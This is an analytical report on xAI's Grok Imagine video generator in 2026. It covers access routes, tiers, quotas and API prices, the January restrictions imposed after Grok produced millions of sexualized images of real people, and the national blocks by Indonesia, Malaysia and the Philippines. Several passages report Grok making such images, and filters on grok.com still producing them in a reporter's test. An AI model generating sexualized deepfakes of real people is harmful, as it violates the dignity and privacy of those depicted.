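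The Grok apps require an xAI account, which people can link to their X login. The apps and grok.com had settings that Grok inside X lacked, and users could download a finished clip or share it directly. Results are private by default, but anyone with a shared link can open it. WIRED reviewed Imagine links that Google had indexed or that people had posted on a forum for deepfake pornography, along with a cache of around 1,200 other links.

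xAI opened the API five days before the release. xAI's *Grok Imagine API* (2026), the company's announcement, lists what developers could do with it: make video from text or from a still image, and edit existing footage, for example by swapping an object or changing the season. The finished file goes back to whoever requested it, so nobody else sees it unless that person publishes it. Developers could also experiment through a console that xAI hosted.

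The announcement names five partner services that also offered the model: fal, ComfyUI, Invideo, Flora and HeyGen. At fal, which runs AI models for developers, a visitor could try prompts in a "Playground" before writing any code. HeyGen had built Grok into its Video Agent, so customers could edit a clip by describing the change they wanted. They could therefore have used Grok Imagine without opening Grok or X, and perhaps without knowing whose model it was. Their account and terms would have been HeyGen's instead of xAI's.

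### What X did for usage

SpaceX described X in its prospectus as the core engine for distributing its AI products, according to a version that ChainCatcher published. Someone who wanted to animate a picture they had found on X would normally have to save it, find a video generator, register, upload the picture, download the result and post it on X. With Grok, they were already logged in on the site where they had found the picture and would post the video.

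Social Media Today noted in August 2025 that TikTok and YouTube already had tools for animating still images and that Instagram was developing one. *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* says that being linked to a social network distinguishes Grok Imagine from the generators of Google, OpenAI and Runway. The distinction is somewhat weaker for Google, because it owns YouTube.

The best evidence that the placement raised use comes from counts of images. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 311,762 images posted by @Grok in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting on that date, about 14 times as many. @Grok had been able to edit pictures since the spring of 2025, so the jump didn't come from a new ability. On 31 December, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a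 bikini.

After that, every public reply advertised the tool. Other users saw the result, usually right below the request that had produced it, and could try the same thing by typing one line. A private app can't spread a habit this way. But Musk has an enormous following, and a fad he started might have taken off from screenshots alone, so the 14-fold rise can't all be credited to @Grok's integration into X.

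The number of images dropped after 8 January, when X began to require a subscription for them. The same day, xAI also began blocking requests for sexualized pictures of real people on @Grok, and those requests had been driving much of the demand. The drop therefore doesn't by itself show that a small obstacle puts a lot of people off.

Nobody outside the company has a breakdown of videos by access route. SpaceX's user totals show that only about a fifth of the people active on X or Grok in March had used any of Grok's AI features, so easy access did not lead most people to use them. The pattern looks similar in Canada, where X had about 8.8 million daily users in April 2025 and xAI reported about 1.3 million users in February 2026, or roughly one for every seven on X.

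### The January limits, route by route

xAI and X announced their restrictions in pieces, and three governments added their own:

| Dates (2026) | Restriction | Where it applied | Did it cover video? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 8 or 9 January | Only paying X users can generate or edit images | @Grok | No |
| From 8 January | No sexualized images of real people | @Grok | Not mentioned |
| From 14 January | No editing of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers | @Grok | Not mentioned |
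| From 14 January | No images of real people in bikinis or underwear, in places where they are illegal | @Grok and the Grok tab in X | Not mentioned |
| From 14 January, according to xAI | No sexualized deepfakes | Grok tab in X, apps and website | Possibly |
| 10 January to 1 February | Government block on Grok | Indonesia | Yes, wherever the block worked |
| 11 to 23 January | Government block on Grok | Malaysia | Yes, wherever the block worked |
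| 16 to 21 January | Government block on Grok | Philippines | Yes, wherever the block worked |

xAI told the Canadian investigators that the subscription requirement began on 8 January. Other accounts date it to Friday 9 January, so it may have started late in the day in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that images had previously been free on X up to a daily limit, and that people could still make them without a subscription in the standalone app.

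Ars Technica's *X's half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn't block free image editing* confirmed that, even within X, users without a subscription could still edit pictures on the desktop site, or in the app by long-pressing an image. The limit mainly kept free users' results out of the public feed. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* called the paywall "pretty leaky".

On 14 January, X's safety team announced that @Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and this time the rule applied to subscribers too. The team also announced a geoblock, a restriction based on the user's location, for images generated "via the Grok account and in Grok in X". As Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down* pointed out, that seems to mean both @Grok and the Grok tab. It doesn't include the apps or grok.com.

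xAI later gave the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada a broader account. It said that on 14 January it had also extended its measures against sexualized deepfakes to the Grok tab, the apps and the website, for all users. Reporters' tests don't fit this very well. On 15 January, Gizmodo asked Grok's website for a picture of Musk in a bikini and got one, and the site was also willing to take the bikini off. A week later, Conger and colleagues wrote that the restrictions had not reached the app or the website.

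xAI may have switched on filters that didn't work well. In any case, Gizmodo's test is better evidence of what a person could do that day than what xAI told a regulator months afterwards. xAI gave the Canadian investigators no figures to show that its measures had worked in the apps or on the website. X said that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half, but the investigators couldn't tell what total it had halved.

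AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) provides independent evidence of a change on X itself. In the samples it describes, the share of images with people in minimal attire fell from over half around the new year to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Most of that drop must have come before the announcement of 14 January, so the earlier measures on @Grok, or people losing interest, are more likely causes than the announcement.

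None of the January announcements mentioned video. The subscription requirement applied to images from @Grok, which doesn't seem to have made videos in its replies. The filters that xAI says it added to the apps and website may have stopped some sexual videos of real people, since the Canadian investigators count video as a kind of deepfake, but such filters don't limit who can use the tool. A free user could animate a photo of a dog in the Grok app throughout January, unless they lived in a country that had blocked it.

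### Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

Of the January restrictions, only the national blocks clearly cut off people's access to video. Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, on 10 January, according to Berry (2026) in *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*. Malaysia followed a day later. Its regulator said the ban would last until X had effective safeguards, especially for women and children, according to Bernama (2026). The Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January.

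The Philippine block lasted five days. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, after X confirmed at a meeting with officials that it had put the required measures in place, as Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reported.

Indonesia restored access on 1 February 2026, on the condition that X keep a written commitment to follow Indonesian law. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) is dated that day, and Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced conditional restoration of access* (2026) gives the same date. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026), dated 26 January, reports that all three countries had restored access by that weekend, which was about a week too early for Indonesia. None of the three governments was still blocking Grok when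 xAI released version 1.0 on 2 February.

It is uncertain how completely the blocks worked. Digital Policy Alert's *Communications and Multimedia Commission lifted temporary restriction on access to Grok application* (2026) describes the Malaysian block as covering the Grok application "on the X platform". Read literally, that excludes grok.com and the separate apps. The phrase was more likely a loose name for Grok as a whole, because a ban that left the website open would not have covered the place where Grok made its most explicit material.

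### What the limits mean for the 1.245 billion

Nearly all of these restrictions began within the 30 days that xAI's figure covers, 3 January to 1 February. xAI could restrict its tool and still report enormous output for the same period because its own limits mostly covered still images on X, while the figure counts videos made through every route.

Shutting down @Grok's replies on X completely would hardly have changed the total number of videos. At the height of the fad, @Grok was posting about 490,000 images a day. If all of them had been videos, they would have been only 1.2% of the 41.5 million videos a day that xAI's figure implies.

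Some free users whom @Grok turned away under the limits probably went to the Grok app, where they could make videos as well as pictures, and that would have raised the count. The scandal may have put other people off using Grok. Without daily figures, there is no way to tell which effect was larger.

The national blocks should have lowered the total of 1.245 billion, but probably not by much. If, for example, Indonesia normally accounted for 4% of Grok Imagine's videos, losing all of them for 22 of the 30 days would have cut the month's output by about 3%. The Malaysian and Philippine blocks were much shorter.

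The paywall introduced on 9 January did not cover Grok's apps or website, so it is not proof that paying subscribers made most of the videos.

### How a limit on one route became a limit on all of them

That last mistake was easy to make because Grok's own message contained it. Free users of the bot on X were told, "Image generation and editing are currently limited to paying subscribers," with no mention that the limit applied to only one way of requesting images. Nolan (2026) quoted the message in Fortune and reported that xAI had restricted Grok's image generation "to paying subscribers only". Bloomberg Government checked the standalone app and reported the limit correctly the same day.

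The error continued after the first day. After X's announcement of 14 January, The Shortcut's *Grok will no longer make people wear bikinis when prompted* reported that xAI was moving "all of Grok's image generation features" behind its paywall. But Gizmodo was able to use the image generator with a free account, through the Grok tab on X's website and in its mobile app. Channels TV (2026) similarly overstated the scope of the geoblock, reporting that it applied to "all Grok and X users", although X had announced it only for Grok inside X.

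By the day of the Imagine release, the limit had spread to video. Social Media Today wrote that X had agreed "to limit Grok image and video generation". This agreement may be why it implied that only paying X users could use version 1.0, since it gave no other reason. eWeek wrote more carefully that xAI had put "some features" behind a paywall, which is accurate but doesn't specify which ones.

People can make the same mistake about privacy. WIRED wrote that Grok's output on X is "public by default", which is true of @Grok's replies in public threads but not of the Grok tab.

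xAI did eventually impose something close to the limit that these reports had described. By 19 March it had stopped free users from making images or videos in the Imagine section of the apps and website, and CTech reported that even brand-new accounts immediately met a demand to upgrade to SuperGrok. Anyone who checks the January headlines against that later rule will find that they seem to match, although the rule didn't exist when version 1.0 came out.

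## What free users and subscribers could generate

When xAI released version 1.0, free users could most likely make six-second clips at 480p, while subscribers got the advertised ten seconds and 720p. xAI published no list of limits at the time, so the evidence comes from news reports, users' complaints about what they had lost, and prices and rules that xAI posted later.

### From subscribers to everyone

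Grok Imagine began in August 2025 as a perk for SuperGrok and Premium+ subscribers on iOS, according to *Grok Video & Grok Imagine Get Major Upgrades*, a blog post by the car accessories company BASENOR. Fritz AI's *Grok AI Pricing* seems to describe that early period. Its 2025 table lists Imagine under the $30-a-month SuperGrok plan and only Aurora, xAI's older image model, under the free plan.

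xAI opened video generation in the Grok app to free users very quickly, by 7 August, and in October it called version 0.9 free on all its products. That phrase set no end date. But Musk had earlier described the tool as free for a limited time, according to LatestLY's *xAI Restricts Grok Imagine Image and Video Generation to SuperGrok Subscribers*, so people who followed his posts had some warning.

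xAI was already limiting free users six months before Grok Imagine existed. Tech.co's *Elon Musk Hikes X Premium+ Plan Following Grok 3 Release* reported in February 2025 that they could generate up to ten images every two hours with Grok. A video takes far more computing than an image, so it would have been strange for xAI to give free users unlimited videos.

### Each tier in early February 2026

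Prices are easier to find than limits, though some date from a year before the release. Tech.co listed Premium+ at $40 a month, up from $22, with Premium at $8 and Basic at $3. ShareAllAI's undated *AI Subscription Comparisons* lists the same prices. Dogra, writing for Indian readers, gave SuperGrok's price as Rs 700 a month or Rs 6,500 a year. At roughly $8 a month, SuperGrok cost Indian customers about as much as X Premium cost Americans.

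As of June 2026, xAI charged developers 5 cents per second of video at 480p and 7 cents at 720p, according to *grok-imagine-video*, the model's page in its developer documentation. The prices were probably the same at launch, because 7 cents a second is $4.20 a minute, the price in *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*. BASENOR lists 5 cents for 720p, but it may have copied the price from the top of xAI's page, where it appears without a resolution.

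The resolution of free clips is harder to establish, and the best evidence is from March. Cubbins (2026) described a new $10 plan, SuperGrok Lite, that let subscribers make six-second videos at 480p, and added that the "exact features it now charges for were completely free last week". Taken literally, this means free users had been getting six-second videos at 480p, but Cubbins may have meant only that making images and videos used to be free.

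The limit on video length is better supported. On the day of the release, King of Computer Media gave six seconds as the limit for free users. About six weeks later, when free access ended, a user quoted in CTech's *New Grok Imagine limits spark user fury* complained that "the free 6-sec videos on Grok Imagine were the best part!"

The table also uses the API limits that TestingCatalog listed and a report by The Biggish, which is the only source for the daily quotas.

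| Tier | Price | Longest clip | Highest resolution | Quota | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 6 seconds | Probably 480p | Unknown | Length: King of Computer Media, 2 February 2026. Resolution: Cubbins, 25 March 2026 |
| X Premium | $8 a month | Probably 10 seconds | Probably 720p | About 10 videos a day at 720p and 200 at 480p (unconfirmed) | Price: Tech.co, February 2025. Length: *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*, March 2026 or later. Resolution and quota: The Biggish, 2 February 2026 |
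| X Premium+ | $40 a month | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Price: Tech.co, February 2025 |
| SuperGrok | $30 a month (Rs 700 in India) | 10 seconds | 720p | Unknown | US price: Fritz AI, 2025. Indian price and limits: Dogra, 3 February 2026 |
| API | $0.05 a second at 480p, $0.07 at 720p | 15 seconds | 720p | Daily limit unknown; 70 requests a minute | Limits on clips: TestingCatalog, around 31 January 2026. Price and request limit: xAI, June 2026 |

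Premium+ subscribers presumably received at least what Premium subscribers did, since they paid five times as much, but no report from February gives their limits.

### Why the accounts disagree

The Russian site vc.ru reportedly wrote that ten-second generation at 720p required payment. Repeated searches in Russian have not found the article, so it is unclear whether its author tried a free account or repeated someone else's claim. That leaves four other accounts, which seem to contradict each other. In January, Dunya News described ten-second clips as free. On 2 February, King of Computer Media wrote that free users could generate six seconds, while Social Media Today described the new version as available to paying users. Dogra also described it that way on 3 February.

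Dunya News differs from the other sources, and its article is the oldest. It covers the longer clips that Musk had announced on 21 January and doesn't mention 720p. xAI may have given everyone ten seconds for about a week, then kept the longer clips for subscribers once version 1.0 was ready. Or Dunya News may have known that Grok Imagine was free and assumed that the upgrade was too. The article doesn't describe anyone making a ten-second clip with a free account.

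A staged rollout explains some of the confusion in January. Dunya News wrote that the feature would "soon be available globally" and that users couldn't yet set a clip's length, but by 27 January at least one user could. xAI was changing the tool so quickly that two people could truthfully report different limits in the same week. The rollout explains less of the confusion after 2 February, when Musk said version 1.0 was in wide release.

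Whether people used X or Grok's own app or website doesn't explain much of the disagreement over access. Social Media Today was writing about X, where xAI had put some image features behind a paywall in January, so its remark may not apply to the Grok app. But Dogra and King of Computer Media both sent readers to Grok's own app or website, one day apart, and described access differently.

Those two accounts could both be right. Dogra wrote that version 1.0 powered "all the image and video creation under the SuperGrok plan", which doesn't establish what free users had. They may have kept an older version or received the new one with a six-second limit. In either case, they would have been able to make videos, but not the kind described in the announcement.

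Location may also have mattered. ShareAllAI describes free access to Grok as limited and dependent on location, and these reports came from outlets in several countries, but none of the reports mentions a regional difference.

A fifth account, *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* from DeepLearning.AI, says the tool was free for "X Basic and Premium users" and that Premium users could make longer videos. If "Basic" means X's $3 subscription, the article leaves out people who paid nothing. But Fritz AI's table uses "Basic" for Grok's free plan. If DeepLearning.AI meant the same thing, its account matches King of Computer Media's, in which free users could make shorter clips and subscribers could make longer ones. The article also calls OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro "now-shuttered", so it dates from late March at the earliest, after free users had lost access. It may therefore mix launch details with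 later ones.

Ten-second clips were therefore very likely limited to subscribers, and 720p was likely limited to them too. A reporter could have checked both on the first day by opening a free account and choosing the longest and sharpest settings, but none of these articles describes such a test.

Dogra reported that SuperGrok came with a free one-week trial for anyone who entered billing details. A person in India could therefore have used the full version to make ten-second 720p clips the day after the release, and would have paid nothing if they cancelled before the trial ended.

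### Ten videos a day, or two hundred

The Biggish reported, without giving a source, that Premium users could make about ten videos a day at 720p, or 200 at 480p. It also lists "Grok Spicy" as one of the tool's models, but Spicy is a mode, so the article's technical details need checking.

The Biggish may have used "Premium" to mean X Premium, but Dogra used "the Premium version of Grok" for SuperGrok, and other writers use the word for any paid plan. The table lists the quotas under X Premium because that is the plan called Premium.

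xAI later confirmed that a quota of this kind existed. In xAI's *FAQ*, last updated on 6 July 2026, the company explained why a video requested at 720p might come out at 480p: the user had reached "the 720p cap for your tier". Until June, each Grok product also had its own daily limit. A small daily allowance at 720p with a larger one at 480p fits both statements, but xAI didn't give the size of either.

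Users' complaints in March provide a rough check. According to CTech, SuperGrok and Premium+ subscribers on Reddit said xAI had cut their quotas by up to 80%, to about ten videos every eight hours, or 30 a day. If that was what remained after an 80% cut, the old limit was 150 a day, which is not far from 200. But CTech also describes the old limit as "dozens per day", which could describe even the reduced limit of 30. The complaints make a limit in the low hundreds plausible but don't confirm it.

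The Biggish's claim that failed generations used up the quota also has some support. On 20 March, Grok's account on X apologized for a "video quota glitch" and said failed attempts shouldn't count against SuperGrok limits. A chatbot wrote that reply, so it is poor evidence of what xAI's system did, but it suggests that users were complaining about the problem.

The reported quotas would have been generous at API prices. Ten ten-second clips a day at 720p would cost a developer $7 a day, or $210 a month. At 480p, 200 six-second clips a day would cost $60 a day, or $1,800 a month, while an X Premium subscriber paid $8 a month. xAI could offer that only if hardly anyone used the full allowance. This is a reason to be a little skeptical of the figure of 200, though companies often set limits that they expect few customers to reach.

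If the lower quota is right, xAI limited even paying users to ten 10-second clips a day at the advertised 720p resolution, or 100 seconds of video. Someone who needed five attempts to get a usable clip would have ended up with two usable clips a day.

### What a longer, sharper clip costs

A ten-second 720p clip has about 3.8 times as many pixels as a six-second 480p clip at the same frame rate. This assumes a 480p frame is 848 pixels wide, as in Cloudflare's *Grok Imagine Video*.

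xAI's API prices don't rise as fast as the pixels:

| Clip | Pixels, compared with the first row | API price |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds at 480p | 1.0 | $0.30 |
| 6 seconds at 720p | 2.3 | $0.42 |
| 10 seconds at 480p | 1.7 | $0.50 |
| 10 seconds at 720p | 3.8 | $0.70 |
| 15 seconds at 720p | 5.7 | $1.05 |

The advertised clip costs a developer 2.3 times as much as the one free users probably got. Length accounts for more of the difference than resolution does. A ten-second clip at 480p costs more than a six-second clip at 720p, although it has fewer pixels. Starting from a still image adds a fifth of a cent.

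xAI's costs may not follow the same pattern as these prices. If computing grew in proportion to the number of pixels, the better clip would cost xAI 3.8 times as much. If it grew with the square of the number of pixels, which is close to the pattern Coignion and colleagues describe for current models, the better clip would cost about 14 times as much. The figure for Grok Imagine could be anywhere in that range, or outside it if xAI generates small frames and enlarges them afterwards.

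At API prices, 1.245 billion six-second clips at 480p would cost about $374 million, and the same number of ten-second clips at 720p would cost about $872 million. xAI almost certainly spent much less than either amount, but the difference of nearly $500 million a month gives an idea of what it would have given away if it had offered everyone the advertised version.

For someone who made a lot of videos, a subscription was much cheaper than the API. The US price of a month of SuperGrok would buy about 43 ten-second 720p clips through the API, or fewer than two a day. The $8 price of X Premium would buy 11.

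xAI's API was also cheap next to its rivals. *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* lists prices per minute that work out to $2 for ten seconds of Google's Veo 3.1 Preview and $5 for ten seconds of Sora 2 Pro, both with audio. Kling 2.5 Turbo matched xAI's 70 cents, but without sound. A low price for developers still left xAI with a cost for each free clip and no payment to cover it.

### Who called it free?

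xAI did, but about version 0.9. Its February post for version 1.0 doesn't use the word, and neither does Musk's post about the "wide release", which Storyboard18 reproduced. Dunya News called the ten-second upgrade free before the release. King of Computer Media ended its article by telling readers that "anyone" could now make ten-second clips in the Grok app, which contradicts the six-second limit it had given earlier.

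xAI's API announcement of 28 January had a section headed "Imagine for everyone", which addressed creators, teachers and parents and was about how easy the tool is to use. The heading could sound like a promise of access for everyone, but the page as a whole advertised a paid service to developers.

xAI invited everyone to try version 1.0 without mentioning that the advertised length and resolution were for subscribers. Because it had called the previous version free, most readers would have had no reason to suspect that the terms had changed. xAI could have mentioned the restriction in one of its several follow-up posts about the new features. This is a fairer criticism than the complaint that xAI promoted version 1.0 as free and then charged for it, which isn't quite accurate.

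xAI offered a basic version for free and charged for a better one, which is an ordinary way to sell a product. Free users got a working video generator even though each clip cost money to make. The SuperGrok trial also let at least some people test the full version before they paid. Nobody has shown that xAI charged people who thought they were using a free service.

That is a good defense of the paywall but a weaker one of the announcement, because people can accept that longer clips cost money and still want to know before they follow the link. In early February, Grok Imagine was free for people who could use the free tier. Ten-second 720p video was probably not free outside the trial, and xAI never said it was.

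### The end of free use in March

Free access to Grok Imagine lasted about six weeks after the release. In *Grok Just Locked Its Best Features Behind a Paywall*, Mussel says xAI ended it on 19 March 2026 without an announcement and severely restricted free text chats the same day.

CTech asked whether this was a glitch or a policy, since the only replies came from Grok's account, which blamed high demand and promised fixes. LatestLY has a better answer, reporting that an xAI employee confirmed on X that image and video generation would be paid only "in the near term" and gave no date for restoring free access.

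LatestLY attributes the decision to rising demand. Many Reddit users suspected that deepfakes, sexual images of minors and the resulting lawsuits were behind it. Both explanations are plausible, because a paywall reduces the number of requests and attaches a payment method to each account. xAI hasn't published anything that shows which mattered more.

Reports also differed on who could still use the tool. LatestLY wrote that xAI had restricted it to SuperGrok subscribers. But a user quoted by CTech had posted a screenshot and said that subscribers to X Premium and higher tiers also had access, and BASENOR lists X Premium as the requirement for video. Cubbins reported that some Premium subscribers couldn't get the tool to work reliably. LatestLY may have relied on the upgrade prompt, which advertised SuperGrok.

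SuperGrok Lite, a $10 plan, arrived less than a week later. Musk shared a screenshot of it instead of announcing it formally. Cubbins, who couldn't find the plan in India, said it included a "handful" of creations each day. The next day, Business Today (2026) reported that xAI was still testing it with selected users, which meant that many people who had just lost free access couldn't subscribe yet.

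If a handful means five, a Lite subscriber who made only videos could generate 150 a month, which would cost $45 through the API. That is decent value for $10, but poor value for someone who had been making similar clips for free.

### What free users get now

In June 2026, xAI replaced paying users' daily quotas with a single weekly allowance that covers chat, voice, coding and Imagine. A video uses much more of this allowance than a chat message. Subscribers who run out can buy extra credits, starting at $5, but xAI says each action then costs more than it does within the plan.

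The same FAQ is good evidence that free video had not returned by July. xAI wrote that subscribers who use up their allowance can still use "Chat and Voice" within the free tier's limits. If Imagine had also had a free allowance, xAI would probably have mentioned it there.

ImagineArt's guide to version 1.5 of the video model contradicts xAI's FAQ, saying that free Grok accounts receive five generation credits a day. ImagineArt sells access to the same model on its own site and gives no source for the number, so xAI's documentation is more reliable. But xAI could have tested a small free allowance in some countries or for some weeks without updating its FAQ.

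xAI's documentation isn't entirely clear either. xAI's *Welcome to Grok* lists images and video among the things people can do with Grok and then says, "Grok is free to start." A new user could easily conclude that they can start making videos for free. The page mentions the weekly allowance, so xAI wrote or revised it in June or later, when free users had probably been locked out for months. This is a better example of a misleading "free" than anything in the February announcement.

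xAI has since combined its Grok and X subscriptions into one. xAI's *Pricing* lists the new plans, which also include Cursor, a tool for writing software with AI:

| Plan | Monthly price | Usage, compared with Plus | What xAI lists for Imagine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | "Limited" | Nothing |
| Plus | $8 | 1 | Imagine, without details |
| Premium | $30 | 4 times | Images and videos |
| Super | $100 | 15 times | 1080p videos of up to 15 seconds |
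| Ultra | $200 | 50 times | Everything in Super |

The free plan offers a limited number of chat and agent requests (an agent carries out tasks for the user). Imagine first appears under Plus, which costs $8 a month, but xAI's description doesn't specify whether that includes video. xAI first mentions videos under Premium, which costs $30 a month. Premium is therefore the cheapest plan that clearly includes video, although Plus may include it too.

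Older articles are easy to misread because the plan names have changed. In February, "Premium" was an $8 subscription to X. The plan with that name now costs $30, and the $8 plan is called Plus. Someone who reads in an older article that Premium includes ten-second videos could buy the $30 plan when the author meant the $8 one.

xAI doesn't say how many videos any of these plans allows. The multiples in the table show only that bigger plans are better value for people who use them fully. The amount of usage in Plus costs $8 there, $7.50 in Premium, about $6.70 in Super and $4 in Ultra.

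At 720p, the newest model also costs developers twice as much as the older one. xAI's *grok-imagine-video-1.5* lists the price as 14 cents a second, or $1.40 for a ten-second clip. A 15-second clip at 1080p, which xAI advertises with Super, costs $3.75. At that price, a free allowance of five such clips a day would be worth more than $560 a month per user.
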